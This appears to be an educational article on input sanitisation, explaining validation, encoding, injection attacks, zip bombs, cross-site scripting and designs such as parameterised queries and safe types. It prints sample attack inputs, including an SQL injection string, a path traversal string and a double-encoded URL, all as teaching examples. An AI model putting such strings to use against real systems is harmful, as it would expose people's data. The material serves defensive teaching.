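# Input sanitisation and whether systems can be designed for arbitrary inputs

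## What is input sanitisation, and what does "correct for any input" mean?

Input sanitisation is the practice of making data from outside a program safe for the program to process. It includes checking the data, converting it to a standard form, and neutralising any part that another program might interpret as a command. Nearly all software needs some sanitisation because it acts on data that its designers did not write and cannot see in advance. In *Secure Input Handling*, lecture notes from Radboud University, Poll (2024) traces most software security problems to input, because most attacks use data crafted to make the program misbehave.

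Designers naturally want a program that behaves correctly for any input. How close they can get depends on the kind of program and on what "correctly" means, which is less obvious than it sounds.

### What counts as an input

An input is any data that reaches a program from outside and can affect what it does. Examples include text that a customer types into a web form, files that the program opens, and packets, the small blocks of data in which networks carry messages. Programs also take in database records, settings from configuration files, and readings from sensors such as thermometers and cameras. MITRE's *CWE-20*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, adds e-mail, file names, cookies (small records that a website leaves in a visitor's browser) and replies from any other system that the program consults. It also includes metadata (data about data), such as a file's stated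 size, which may be false.

Designers regularly overlook an input channel. In 2016 the artist collective !Mediengruppe Bitnik published a book whose title was a line of JavaScript, the programming language that web browsers run. As Poll recounts, the title exposed security holes in the websites of quite a few online bookshops, whose makers had presumably never considered that an attacker could write a book title. Another researcher showed that a malformed photograph on a passport's chip could trigger bugs in commercial passport readers. Poll advises treating every input as untrusted. Untrusted input is any data whose content the designer does not control, and it may be malicious or merely wrong.

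Poll compares malicious input to poison, which has to be digested before it can hurt anyone. The input does no damage while a program only passes it along, but it can once a parser takes it apart according to the rules of a format or language.

### The basic operations, on one date field

Suppose a hotel's booking page has a field for the arrival date, and a guest types "31 April". April has 30 days.

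To say what should happen next, the hotel needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do for each input. *Date and Time on the Internet* (Klyne and Newman, 2002) already provides part of one. It defines a standard date format with four digits for the year, two for the month and two for the day, separated by hyphens. The text "2026-04-31" fits that pattern, but a separate table in the standard limits April to 30 days, so a program that checks only the pattern will miss the error. Even this small specification leaves the validity of some inputs unsettled. Timekeepers occasionally add an extra second to a minute and announce it only a few weeks ahead, so nobody can say today whether a time far in the future that ends in second 60 is valid.

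The parser splits the guest's text into a year, a month and a day. Validation checks whether the result is acceptable and rejects it if not. What counts as acceptable depends on the use. Poll points out that a future date is wrong for a date of birth and a past one is wrong for a hotel booking. Canonicalisation converts different spellings of the same value into one standard form, so that "30/4/2026" and "30 April 2026" both become "2026-04-30". It does not ensure that the date exists. One of Poll's examples turns 31-4-2022 into 31/4/2022, which is still invalid because April has only 30 days.

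The remaining operation, encoding, matters because the booking program hands the date on to something else. Say a clerk searches for arrivals on a given day. The program builds a command for the database in SQL, the usual language for such commands, by placing the clerk's text between two quotation marks. The marks tell the database where the data begins and ends. Now somebody types this into the field:

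`2026-04-30' OR '1'='1`

The first quotation mark in that text ends the data early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. It then fetches every booking that has this date or satisfies "1 equals 1", which is every booking in the hotel. This is an injection, an attack in which an interpreter (a program that carries out written commands) reads data as an instruction. Encoding, also called escaping, prevents this by rewriting the characters that have a special meaning so that the database reads them as plain text. For instance, it can put a backslash in front of each quotation mark.

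People often confuse validation with encoding, and Poll insists on the difference. Validation rejects an input outright, while encoding lets it through in altered form. They also address different problems. "31 April" makes no sense to the hotel, whereas a quotation mark may be valid data that causes trouble in the database. Validation can solve both problems in a date field, since no real date in the standard form contains a quotation mark, but it can't in the surname field. MITRE's example is O'Reilly, a valid name whose apostrophe is also SQL's quotation mark. The program has to encode the name or find some other way to keep it out of the command.

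The terminology is inconsistent. Poll uses "sanitisation" for encoding alone, while many programmers use it for the whole practice. Some would apply it to trimming stray spaces from a login name, which one could equally call canonicalisation. MITRE now discourages analysts from filing real vulnerabilities under "improper input validation", partly because they so often use that category for faults in how a program transformed its input.

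A program can also repair the date instead of rejecting it, and software varies in how it handles such dates. According to MySQL's manual page *Server SQL Modes*, this widely used database rejects "2004-04-31" with an error by default. With strict checking off, it stores "0000-00-00" and issues a warning. Another setting stores the impossible date as typed. JavaScript's newer date tool has an option called "constrain", which picks the closest day in the same month, here 30 April, according to MDN's *Temporal.PlainDate*. *Temporal.PlainDate* by TC39, the committee that maintains the language, makes this the default when a program supplies year, month and day separately; the alternative is "reject". A bug report filed with PHP (2021), another language common on websites, shows 34 March becoming 3 April, where the user had expected PHP to reject the date. By the same arithmetic, 31 April would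 become 1 May.

So a guest's slip can produce an error message, an empty date, 30 April, 31 April or 1 May. Poll accepts that such corrections can be friendly but thinks they may create more problems than they solve. That seems right for a hotel. The guest may have meant the last day of April or the last day of March, and the hotel can find out which by asking again but not by applying a rule.

### Three standards of correctness

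Several of those outcomes follow a rule in a manual, so the software is doing what its makers specified. Whether a program is correct depends on the standard it is judged by, and people use "correct for any input" to refer to at least three different standards.

The weakest meaning of "correct for any input" is that the program never does harm. Harm here means the consequences MITRE lists: crashing the program or exhausting the machine's resources, exposing confidential data, and altering data or running an attacker's commands. A stricter meaning is that the program accepts every valid input and rejects every invalid one. A third meaning, and the one most users want, is that the program gives the right answer for every valid input.

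Let X be the set of all possible inputs, V the subset of valid inputs, and s(x) the answer that the specification requires for a valid input x.

- **No harm:** for every x in X, what the program does is not on the list of harms.
- **Exact acceptance:** for every x in X, the program accepts x if and only if x is in V.
- **Right answers:** for every x in V, the program's output is s(x).

The date field shows how much these standards differ. A booking page that refuses whatever the guest types does no harm in this sense, but it is useless. More realistically, suppose a London hotel's specification puts the day before the month, but its programmer is used to the American order. The program encodes everything it sends to the database and never crashes, but when a guest types "04/05/2026" for 4 May, it books 5 April. Nothing leaked and no attacker gained anything, so the program met the first standard,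 but it failed the third on a valid input. Klyne and Newman describe a similar date, "10/11/1996", as completely unsuitable for international exchange because different countries read it differently. In MITRE's O'Reilly case, deleting the apostrophe likewise lowers the risk of an injection but records the wrong name.

A program can also meet the third standard but fail another. It might book every real date correctly but pass a stray quotation mark to the database as part of a command, which violates the first standard. Or it might handle all real dates properly but turn 31 April into 30 April, which violates only exact acceptance. Evidence that a program meets one standard is therefore rather weak evidence that it meets the others.

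The three standards also require different amounts of knowledge. A designer can often rule out harm without knowing what the guest meant, by limiting what the booking page can do. Exact acceptance requires a complete definition of V. The third standard requires someone to specify s(x) for every valid x. Even then, the specification may not match what people want, and checking the program against it won't reveal the mismatch.

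### From garbage to attack

The worry about bad input is older than electronic computers. Charles Babbage, who designed programmable calculating machines, wrote in 1864 that people had twice asked him whether the right answers would come out if someone put in the wrong figures. He wrote that he could not understand the confusion of ideas behind such a question. The remark appears in Improbable Research's *Garbage In / Garbaged Out presaged* (2010).

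The slogan "garbage in, garbage out" dates from the computers of the 1950s. Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) traces its earliest printed use to a November 1957 newspaper article about the US Army's programmers, where "garbage" meant sloppy programming, not bad data. By October 1961 a Virginia newspaper was using the phrase for the quality of the information people gave the machine. Two months later a reader of the *Los Angeles Times* complained that data processing people had coined the word "to defend their position", and argued that a proper system should include controls on input, processing and output. That argument is most of the case for input sanitisation, and it makes the designer responsible for anticipating bad input.

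Early users of the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" mostly had errors in mind, but Poll also considers attackers. Software will process nonsense and behave nonsensically, and some of that behaviour is what an attacker wants. Poll writes that the slogan becomes "Malicious Garbage In, Security Incident Out" if the attacker controls the garbage.

An attacker also makes ordinary measures of reliability misleading, because attackers can choose the input that causes a failure. Suppose the date field accepts ten characters, each from the 95 on an ordinary English keyboard, and exactly one of the possible texts makes the program expose its database. There are 95 to the power of 10 such texts, about 6 × 10^19. A tester who tried a million random ones every second would need nearly two million years to try that many. The program would rate as extremely reliable by any ordinary measure, but an attacker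 who had read the code could type the one bad text on the first attempt.

Let p(x) be the probability that input x arrives, and let b(x) be 1 if the program misbehaves on x and 0 if it does not. The average failure rate is the sum of p(x)b(x) over all inputs. Testing under normal use estimates this rate only for the p that normal users produce. An attacker can change p by sending only an input on which the program misbehaves, which raises the failure rate to 1. The failure rate is zero under every p only if b(x) = 0 for every x. This is a worst-case requirement, and a low average failure rate is poor evidence that a program meets it.

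Poll gives an example from SSH, a protocol (an agreed sequence of messages) for logging in to a distant computer. Normally the user's machine sends a password and the server replies with a message that the login has succeeded. A flaw disclosed in 2018 in libssh, one implementation of SSH, let a user's machine log in by skipping the password and sending the success message to the server. Ordinary use would never have exposed this flaw, because an honest user's machine never sends the server that message. People notice a bug in the normal sequence at once because nobody can log in, but Poll notes that bugs in abnormal sequences may survive for decades. Klyne and Newman had a milder form of this concern when they left rarely used options out of their date format: people seldom exercise such options in testing, so they are less likely to find errors in parsing them.

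Rare inputs matter even without attackers, because a service that handles a billion requests a day meets a one-in-a-billion input about once a day. Operators can still use averages at that scale, for example to estimate how many failures to expect, but averages are almost useless against an attacker who can find the bad input.

### Programs without a written rule

All of this assumes that someone could, in principle, write down V and s(x). Nobody has done so for a learned model, which is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Suppose the hotel also uses such a model to read handwritten dates from scanned booking forms. The model's input is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each dot in the image. In training, a computer adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the model's answers match the labels people gave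 to thousands of sample images. Nobody states a rule for which grids show a 7 and which show a 1. The hotel can still check the model's output against the calendar and catch a "31 April", but it has no comparable table for the image itself. "Valid input" and "right answer" therefore depend on what a person would see in the scan. An attacker may be able to alter the dots so slightly that a person sees no change but the model outputs a different date.

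## How are inputs checked and cleaned, step by step?

When valid inputs can be specified, programmers largely agree on the order of the steps. The program limits the input's size, decodes it, canonicalises it, validates it and parses it into a typed value. When it later passes the data to another program, it encodes the data for that program. Each step relies on the earlier ones, and many vulnerabilities come from missing or misplaced steps.

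Poll recommends checking input at choke-points, small gateways that all incoming data has to pass through, so that data can't get around the checks by an obscure route. These gateways have to be on the hotel's own server because an attacker can bypass the booking page and send the server any text, even if the page shows a calendar on which guests can click only real dates.

### Size limits and decoding

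A maximum size limits the memory and time that one input can use. Without it, a surname entry of several gigabytes could stop the booking system before any other check ran. A minimum size is also useful because, according to Poll, empty strings are notorious for causing strange behaviour.

The receiver has to decode the data to undo changes that software made for transport. When a guest submits the booking form, for example, the browser may send O'Brien as `O%27Brien`, where %27 is the code for an apostrophe. If validation runs before decoding, it examines the wrong text. MITRE's *CWE-180*, a catalogue entry on steps in the wrong order, includes a product that searched web addresses for "<" and similar characters before decoding them, so the percent codes for those characters got through.

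The program should also decode only once. Poll describes a web address containing `%%30%30` that crashed the Chrome browser in 2015. The code `%30` stands for the digit 0, so decoding once gives `%00`, the code for a null character. Chrome apparently decoded the text a second time and could not handle the null character this produced. A security check between the two rounds would have found only a percent sign and two zeros.

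### Canonicalisation and the zip bomb

After canonicalisation, each value has only one spelling for validation to check. The name Åke, for instance, can reach a computer as three characters, or as four if the ring over the A is a separate character. The two versions look the same on screen, but a simple comparison treats them as different names. OWASP's *Encode and Escape Data*, a checklist from a non-profit that publishes security advice, includes converting such text to a standard form.

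Canonicalising a path after checking it can open a security hole. MITRE's example is a program that should only open files in a folder called `/safe_dir/`. It checks that the requested path starts with that name and then works out the path's standard form. If an attacker asks for `/safe_dir/../`, the path passes the check, but two dots mean "go up one folder", so the standard form is `/`, the top of the file system. The fix is to work out the standard form first and then check it.

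But canonicalising first means running complicated code on unvalidated data. Poll calls this a chicken-and-egg situation. The classic example is the zip bomb, a small compressed file that expands enormously when a program unpacks it. Virus scanners and spam filters have to unpack files to inspect them, so the security check itself exposes the system to the attack.

The best-known zip bomb, 42.zip, is 42,374 bytes long and contains zip files nested six layers deep. According to *A better zip bomb* (Fifield, 2019), unpacking the top layer produces a harmless 0.6 megabytes, but unpacking all six produces 4.5 petabytes, or 4.5 million gigabytes. Most programs unpack only one layer, so Fifield designed a bomb that needs only one. The usual compression method for zip files can't shrink data by a factor of more than 1,032. Fifield got around this limit by making many files in the archive share a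 single block of highly compressed data.

Let X be the size of the archive in bytes and N the number of files it appears to contain. Each file adds about 81 bytes of labels and pointers, which leaves about X − 81N bytes for the shared block. The total output is then roughly

1,032 × N × (X − 81N)

This is largest when the labels and pointers take up half the archive, and the output then grows with the square of X. With 250 files, Fifield's archive is exactly the same size as 42.zip and unpacks to 5.5 gigabytes in one step. A 10-megabyte version unpacks to 281 terabytes. The 250-file archive is smaller than most photographs, so a limit on upload size does little to stop it.

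XML, a text format for structured data, allows a similar attack because a file can define abbreviations that refer to other abbreviations. If each of nine abbreviations stands for ten copies of the one before, the last expands to a billion copies of the original text. Poll cites an XML file of less than a kilobyte that grows to over three gigabytes. The attack is called Billion Laughs because the repeated text was "lol".

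Poll suggests two solutions to this dilemma. One is to validate in stages, starting with a minimal check that makes canonicalisation safe. The other is to set a fixed limit on the memory or time the canonicalising code can use, and stop it when it reaches that limit. A limit seems the better defence against zip bombs because it doesn't depend on recognising one in advance.

Decompressing data safely is still easy to get wrong. Python programs often fetch web data through a library called urllib3, which can read a long response in small pieces to save memory. In December 2025, OSV's *GHSA-2xpw-w6gg-jr37* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, disclosed that this feature mishandled highly compressed data. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1996* (2026) describes how a response could then get past the library's safeguards when urllib3 followed a redirect to another web address. Versions from 2.6.0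 up to 2.7.0 could also unpack a whole response when the program had requested only part of it, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-44432* (2026). Another public database, GCVE, lists 298 vulnerabilities of this general type. One, from March 2026, let users of the chat software Mattermost exhaust a server's memory by uploading a zip bomb.

### Allowlists, denylists and deletion

Validation comes next, using either an allowlist, which accepts only what it lists as good, or a denylist, which rejects only what it lists as bad. MDN's *Input validation* recommends allowlists over denylists because they refuse anything the rule's author did not consider. The page shows both ways to check that a number lies between 0 and 10. The allowlist version accepts the input if it is at least 0 and at most 10, while the denylist version rejects the input if it is below 0 or above 10 and accepts everything else.

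The two rules are equivalent for numbers, but not for a word such as "abc". In JavaScript, checking whether a word like this is greater than, less than or at least some number always gives false. The allowlist rejects "abc" because "at least 0" is false. The denylist accepts it because "below 0" and "above 10" are both false.

OWASP's *Validate All Inputs* also recommends allowlists over denylists. Poll adds that allowlists are more reliable when canonicalisation is faulty or missing, because an unusual spelling of a forbidden value can easily get past a list of bad values but probably won't match a list of good ones.

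Some programs delete forbidden text instead of rejecting the input, which can create the very thing they are trying to remove. Debian's *CVE-2005-3123* describes such a flaw in GNUMP3D, a program for streaming music. To keep users inside the music folder, GNUMP3D removed every ".." and every "//" from the path they requested. An attacker could send this:

`/.//..//////././`

Deleting the ".." leaves a single long run of slashes. Deleting the slashes in pairs removes the whole run, which brings together two dots that had been far apart:

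`/.././`

The cleaned path now contains the forbidden "..", so the attacker can read files outside the music folder. Poll notes that there are many similar vulnerabilities. A program that deletes text has to repeat the deletion until nothing changes. It is simpler to reject the path, or to work out which folder it really leads to and check that folder against an allowlist, as in MITRE's corrected example.

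### Valid inputs that filters refuse

A rule that is too broad rejects valid input. Bogk's *Doing Right by Neighbor O'Hara*, a mock sermon in the hacker magazine PoC||GTFO, describes an invented neighbour called O'Hara, who was born on 1 January 1970, lives in the English town of Scunthorpe and works for AT&T. A naive filter could refuse any of these details, although all are valid. Her name contains an apostrophe, which SQL uses as a quotation mark, and her employer's contains an ampersand, which has a special meaning in web pages. Many computers count time from the start of 1970, so they store her birth date as zero, which a careless check may treat as a missing value. The name of her town contains a sequence of letters that an obscenity filter may block.

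Poll gives the real example of the Dutch city of 's-Hertogenbosch, whose name begins with an apostrophe. Filters that delete characters cause a different kind of damage. *Don't try to sanitize input. Escape output* (2020), an article on the programmer Ben Hoyt's website, describes a hypothetical couple who sign up as "Bob & Jane Smith". The filter removes the ampersand, so the entry looks like the name of one person, Bob, whose middle name is Jane.

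Such mistakes mostly hurt honest people. An attacker whose text is rejected can try something else, but O'Hara needs to enter her real surname. A stricter allowlist would make the problem worse, since one that accepts only the letters A to Z also rejects Åke. Allowlists work well for dates, room types and booking numbers, where the set of valid inputs is small or follows a rule. For names, Bogk would check only that the characters are valid, and would handle special characters at output.

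Bogk says that using validation to prevent injection is like washing one's hands for a broken leg. This goes too far, since validation does prevent injection in fields like the arrival date.

### Parse, don't validate

A program that has checked a date still has to remember that it did so. One way to ensure this is to convert the text into a typed value, meaning a value that the programming language labels as a particular kind of data, such as a date or a whole number. The programmer Alexis King made the case for this in *Parse, don’t validate*, an essay from 2019. Here is the hotel's date field without the technique:

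```
function book(text):
    if not isValidDate(text): reject
    reserveRoom(text)

function reserveRoom(arrival: Text):
    ...
```

And here it is with the technique:

```
function book(text):
    date = parseDate(text)    # rejects if no such date exists
    reserveRoom(date)

function reserveRoom(arrival: Date):
    ...
```

Both versions reject "31 April". They differ when a colleague later adds a second way to book, such as e-mail, and forgets the check. In the first version, `reserveRoom` accepts any text, so the program stores whatever arrives. In the second, it accepts only a `Date`, and the only way to get one from text is through `parseDate`. In a language that checks types before the program runs, the compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) rejects the colleague's code. As King explains, the validating function checks that the date is real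 but doesn't preserve that information, while the parsing function passes it on in the `Date` it returns.

King also wants the program to parse all the data before acting on any of it. Otherwise the hotel might charge a guest's card, then discover that the arrival date does not exist and have to reverse the payment. Scattering checks through the rest of the code like this is called shotgun parsing.

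Poll gives the example of the flaw behind Blaster, a worm (a program that spreads itself from machine to machine) that hit Windows computers in 2003. The vulnerable code checked that a web address was valid and that it would fit into the memory set aside for it. The next lines copied the address character by character until they reached a slash, but some addresses that passed the checks had no slash, so the copying ran past the end of that memory. The check and the code after it split the address by different rules, which is called a parser differential. If a single function had split the address into its parts, the later code would not have needed to search for the slash.

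King concedes that rewriting a program in this way isn't always easy. It is also harder to keep the parsing code consistent with the rest of the program in a language that doesn't check types in advance. And a type guarantees only what the parser checked. A `Date` is a real day, but if the parser reads "04/05/2026" in the American order, the London hotel still books the wrong day.

### One surname, three destinations

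Suppose Ms O'Brien's surname has passed every check and the program stores it exactly as she typed it. The hotel then uses it in a database query, on a web page that greets her, and in that page's JavaScript. The apostrophe can cause trouble in all three places, but each needs a different remedy.

| Destination | What an unencoded apostrophe can do | Encoded form |
|---|---|---|
| SQL query, between single quotation marks | End the data early | `O''Brien` |
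| Web page, inside a tag's single-quoted attribute | End the attribute early | `O&#39;Brien` |
| Script, inside a single-quoted string | End the string early | `O\'Brien` |

Standard SQL doubles the apostrophe. Some databases also accept a backslash, and Poll warns that the details vary between them. HTML, the language of web pages, replaces the apostrophe with a code that begins with an ampersand and ends with a semicolon. JavaScript puts a backslash before it.

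None of these forms works everywhere. If the program encodes the name for HTML on arrival, the database stores `O&#39;Brien`. A clerk who searches for O'Brien won't find her, and her name will appear in the hotel's letters as "Ms O&#39;Brien". The script needs the backslash, but a web page would display it. Poll describes cases that need two encodings because some JavaScript functions turn text into HTML. The order of the encodings then matters.

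The wrong encoding can even create a vulnerability. MITRE's *CWE-116*, an entry on faulty encoding, gives the example of a program that encodes a user name for HTML and then uses it in an operating system command. The HTML code for an apostrophe ends in a semicolon, which separates commands in that setting. When an attacker types an apostrophe, the program's own encoding therefore adds the separator.

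PHP's magic quotes feature was meant to clean all incoming data once, on arrival, by automatically adding backslashes to prevent SQL injection. But the default encoding was not right for every database, and it did nothing to make text safe for web pages. Poll recounts that PHP's maintainers came to regard the feature as a mistake and removed it in 2012. The underlying problem, according to Bogk, is that nobody can know at input where the data will end up. A developer may add a new destination years later, and data that was safe for all the old ones may be dangerous there.

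The usual advice is to store the name as typed and encode it on output, when the program knows which language the name will be inserted into. OWASP recommends doing this just before the data reaches the target system, with a tested routine for each kind of encoding. Many tools for building web pages now encode for HTML automatically. For databases, Poll and Hoyt prefer parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately.

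Output encoding also has a drawback. By the time data leaves the program, it may be unclear which parts came from a stranger and which the hotel's programmers wrote. Poll's answer is to encode anything that is not clearly meant to contain special characters.

That rule fails when users are supposed to supply formatting. If the hotel lets guests write reviews with bold text and links, encoding everything would turn their formatting into visible code. Hoyt's solution is an allowlist of HTML tags, which mark up text, and attributes, which set the tags' properties. Hoyt warns that this is harder than it looks. For example, an image tag can carry an attribute that runs a script if the image fails to load, so permitting the tag is safe only if the program also restricts its attributes. Hoyt recommends using a mature library that security specialists have reviewed.

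### Cleaning that ran too late

An encoding step can look correct but be useless if it is in the wrong place, as a flaw at the data company Snowflake showed in June 2026. Snowflake keeps some of its code in public on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. Whenever anyone opened an issue (a public report or question) about this code, an automated script copied its title to send to Jira, the company's internal system for tracking work. The title was untrusted input because any GitHub user could write one.

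The script originally received the title safely, as a separate piece of data, according to Wiz (2026), the security company that found the flaw. After a change that went live on 18 June, GitHub instead pasted the title directly into the script's text before the script started. The script then put backslashes in front of any quotation marks, but by the time this cleaning command ran, the computer had already read the title as part of the script. A quotation mark in the title could therefore end the data and start a new command.

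The script also had a condition that seemed to restrict who could trigger it. It compared a user name with that of one particular bot, but the user name was always missing for this type of event, so everyone passed.

Wiz's automated security agent found the flaw on 23 June and used it to obtain a password-like token that could read Snowflake's internal engineering and security projects. Snowflake fixed the script the same day and reported no sign that anyone else had got in. Its logs are not public, so the only public evidence for that claim is what the two companies have said.

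Wiz at first wrongly blamed the change on Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. *GitHub disputes Wiz's claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* (The Next Web, 2026) traces the unsafe lines to an August 2025 edit that GitHub attributes to a Snowflake engineer. Copilot had changed a different file in the same batch of edits. Wiz's chief technology officer later confirmed to ITPro, in *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw* (2026), that Copilot had not created those lines, but added that GitHub's automated code scanner had examined them and missed the problem. GitHub had published a warning against this exact pattern a month before the edit. Snowflake fixed the flaw by going back to passing the title as separate data, rather than by adding the backslashes earlier.

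## Can software be built so that inputs need no cleaning?

Snowflake's repair passed the issue title as separate data, which made the backslashes unnecessary. Several other designs also remove the point at which an input could do damage, so programmers no longer have to recognise dangerous text. Each deals with one class of error and has its own limits.

### Parameterised queries

Instead of pasting the clerk's text into an SQL command, the hotel's booking program can use a parameterised query, which sends the two separately:

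```
pasted:         query("SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE arrival = '" + text + "'")
parameterised:  query("SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE arrival = ?", text)
```

The question mark is a placeholder. The program first sends the command with the placeholder in it, and the database parses this as an instruction to fetch the rows of `bookings` in which `arrival` equals a value still to come. Then the program supplies the value. If somebody types the earlier attack, `2026-04-30' OR '1'='1`, the database treats the whole string, including the quotation marks, as one value to compare with the arrival dates. It finds no match or reports that the string isn't a date.

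No input value can change the structure of a parameterised query. Let parse(q) be the structure that the database derives from a command q. If the program pastes a value v into the command, the structure is parse(before + v + after), where before and after are the text on either side of v, so the structure depends on v. In a parameterised query the structure is parse(q), which does not contain v, so nobody needs a list of dangerous characters. Escaping works only if the programmer's list of special characters matches the database's.

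This assumes that the database receives the command and the values separately. Some libraries imitate the feature by escaping the values and inserting them into the command before sending it. In that case, the guarantee depends on the escaping being correct.

A parameterised query stops input from changing the structure of a command, but the command can still return data the user shouldn't see. In SQL's pattern searches a percent sign matches any text, so a hotel guest who types `%` into a name search may get every guest's name. Someone who changes the booking number in a web address may see a stranger's booking if the program doesn't check whose it is.

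Placeholders can't stand for table or column names either, because the database needs those names to work out the structure. If clerks can choose which column to sort by, the program has to put the column's name into the command itself. The safe way is to use an allowlist, where the program looks up the clerk's choice in a fixed list and inserts its own text for that column.

Queries assembled from fragments are another weak spot. A search page may have ten optional filters and add a piece of SQL for each one the user fills in. This is safe if programmers wrote every piece and all the values go through placeholders, but a single piece containing the user's text makes injection possible again. The mistake can also come later, when another program reads a stored surname from the hotel's database and pastes it into a new query because its programmer assumed stored data was harmless.

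### Templates that encode by context

Web pages are harder to protect because the server usually sends the browser a single text that mixes the programmer's HTML with data from strangers. In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker's text runs as a script in another visitor's browser. The script has that visitor's access to the site, so it can read private information and send it elsewhere.

A context-aware template chooses the encoding for each piece of data automatically. web.dev's *Prevent DOM-based cross-site scripting vulnerabilities with Trusted Types*, a guide for web developers, recommends such templates over joining strings to make HTML. Here is one for the hotel, with gaps in curly brackets:

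```
<p>Welcome, {name}</p>
<a href="{website}">Your website</a>
<script>var guest = {name};</script>
```

The template engine, which fills in the gaps, reads the fixed text from the start and tracks how a browser would interpret each point. The first gap, `{name}`, is in ordinary page text, so the engine encodes the name for HTML. The second is a link address, where encoding is not enough because an address that begins with `javascript:` can run code when someone clicks on it, so the engine checks how the address begins before encoding it. The third gap is `{name}` again, but inside JavaScript, so the engine writes the name as a quoted JavaScript string.

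This guarantee is weaker than the database's because the browser still parses the stranger's text along with everything else. If the engine and the browser interpret the context differently, this parser differential may allow an attack. Wang, Bangert and Kern warn in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, an account of Google's web code, that many browsers have undocumented behaviour. Some guess a file's type from its content and ignore its label.

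Templates also fail when programmers can override them. Many let a programmer mark a value as safe and skip the encoding, which is convenient but unsafe when the value comes from a guest. Google's rules allow a template system only if developers can't suppress or change the encoding it applies.

### Types that only a safe constructor can produce

After a page reaches the browser, scripts can still change it through the DOM, the browser's internal model of the page. For example, a script might take a search term from the web address and assign it to the `innerHTML` property, which interprets text as HTML. If the term contains code, the browser may run it. This is called DOM-based XSS, and the text may never pass through the server's templates.

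Google's remedy resembles the `Date` type that only `parseDate` could produce. Wang and colleagues call a function or property that can turn text into code a sink. Google's compilers reject direct use of the dangerous sinks, and developers use replacements that accept only special types. The replacement for `innerHTML` takes a value of type `SafeHtml`, which comes only from approved constructors known as builders. There are four ways to build such a value:

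- from text that a programmer wrote directly into the source code, which an attacker can't control
- by running untrusted text through a sanitiser that removes anything that might execute
- from a strict template
- through a special builder that accepts anything, but only after a security expert has reviewed the code that uses it

Google needed six types because text that is safe in one place may be dangerous in another. A link that a visitor may click on has a different type from an address that a page loads scripts from. The `<link>` tag is harder to classify because it can load a harmless icon or a style sheet, depending on another attribute, so Google used one function to set the address and that attribute and check them together.

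Again, the reasoning does not depend on the input. Every value that reaches a protected sink has a safe type, every value of a safe type came from a builder, and every builder produces only safe values. Security experts can therefore examine a few builders and exceptions instead of tens of millions of lines of code. But the reasoning relies on a complete list of sinks and on types that nobody can fake. Wang and colleagues concede that the second condition fails in JavaScript and TypeScript, where a developer can get a value past the compiler by relabelling it. They consider this negligible in practice because such code looks odd enough for reviewers to notice.

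Trusted Types moves the check into the browser. As Google (2020) explains, the browser stops dangerous functions from accepting plain strings and allows only objects that the site's own policy has created. The browser checks the object at runtime, so relabelling a string in the source code doesn't get it past the check. The policy still has to be sound, because one that returns every string unchanged would let an attacker's code through.

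### Taint tracking

Taint tracking leaves the dangerous functions in place and looks for untrusted data on its way to them. A tool marks data from outside as tainted and carries the mark along as the program copies or combines the data:

```
name = readForm("surname")       # tainted
greeting = "Welcome, " + name    # tainted, because name is
page.innerHTML = greeting        # warning: tainted data at a sink
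```

Under the basic rule, a result is tainted if any value used to compute it is tainted. An approved encoding step removes the taint. Some tools apply this rule to source code without running it, while others track the data as the program runs.

Taint tracking can find flaws in existing code without a rewrite, but the tool has to follow every route the data takes. If the program saves the surname in a database and another program reads it back, the mark may disappear. Treating everything from the database as tainted would avoid this but cause many false alarms. Wang and colleagues note that the data behind an XSS attack often passes through servers, databases and browsers, and that a single tool has difficulty covering them all. A tool with only one kind of mark would also remove it after HTML encoding, even from text that is going into a script.

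Google chose safe types partly for this reason. Its compilers ban a dangerous function wherever it appears, without trying to trace where the data came from. Taint tracking is much like a denylist, since it reports the dangerous routes it can find and data on any route it misses gets through, whereas the type check is much like an allowlist and rejects any value that lacks the right type.

### Memory-safe languages

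Programs written in C and C++ can read and write memory by address. If a program sets aside 20 bytes for a surname and copies in 30, the last ten overwrite whatever comes next. An attacker who chooses those ten bytes carefully may be able to take over the program, as the Blaster worm did.

In a memory-safe language, a program can reach item i in a list of n items, numbered from 0, only if 0 ≤ i < n. If it tries to reach any other item, it stops or reports an error. These languages also prevent a program from using memory it has already released for reuse. Java keeps memory available for as long as the program can still reach it. Rust's compiler works out how long each piece of memory will last and rejects code that might use it afterwards.

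These rules apply to what the program does with memory, so they hold for any input. They don't make the program correct. A failed check can crash it, and a Rust program can still paste text into an SQL command or read a date in the wrong order. A parser with a machine-checked proof can also rule out some of those misreadings.

Rust also has an exception for blocks marked `unsafe`, where programmers can do things that the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware or calling C code. According to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), about 4% of the Rust code in Android, Google's operating system for phones, is in such blocks.

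### What happened at Google

The best measurements of these designs come from Google, which developed them and is their largest user. Wang and colleagues first counted the DOM-based XSS flaws found in one actively developed web application. There were ten in the year before its team adopted the safe types, two during the year of conversion and one in the year after. If the rate had not changed, the chance that at most one of the eleven flaws from the first and last years would fall in the last is 12 in 2,048, or about 0.6%. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the drop, but the team was an early adopter that followed the rules strictly, and its engineers spent a year going through old code.

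From early 2018, Google applied the checks to all its JavaScript except old files. DOM-based XSS then made up a falling share of the serious flaws that outsiders reported. A growing proportion of the remaining XSS flaws came from old code, even though the amount of exempted code was shrinking. One would expect this pattern if the checks were working, and a general improvement in security would not obviously produce it.

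*Secure by Design* (Dworken and Weichselbaum, 2025) reports that Google has cut XSS flaws more than tenfold, while adding applications and raising the rewards it pays outside researchers for finding flaws. Hundreds of complex applications use Google's most protected web framework, a shared base of ready-made code. For three years, researchers reported fewer than one XSS flaw a year across all of them.

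These numbers exclude unreported flaws, but the higher rewards make it unlikely that researchers had stopped looking. It is harder to tell how much each measure contributed, because the framework has eleven controls against injection. A DOM-based attack would have to get past the compiler's check, Trusted Types and a third control that restricts which scripts may run. Guðmundsson (2023), in *Eliminating XSS by adopting Trusted Types*, reports that Trusted Types alone would prevent at least 61% of the DOM-based flaws in the reward programme's data. That is well below what Google reports for the controls combined.

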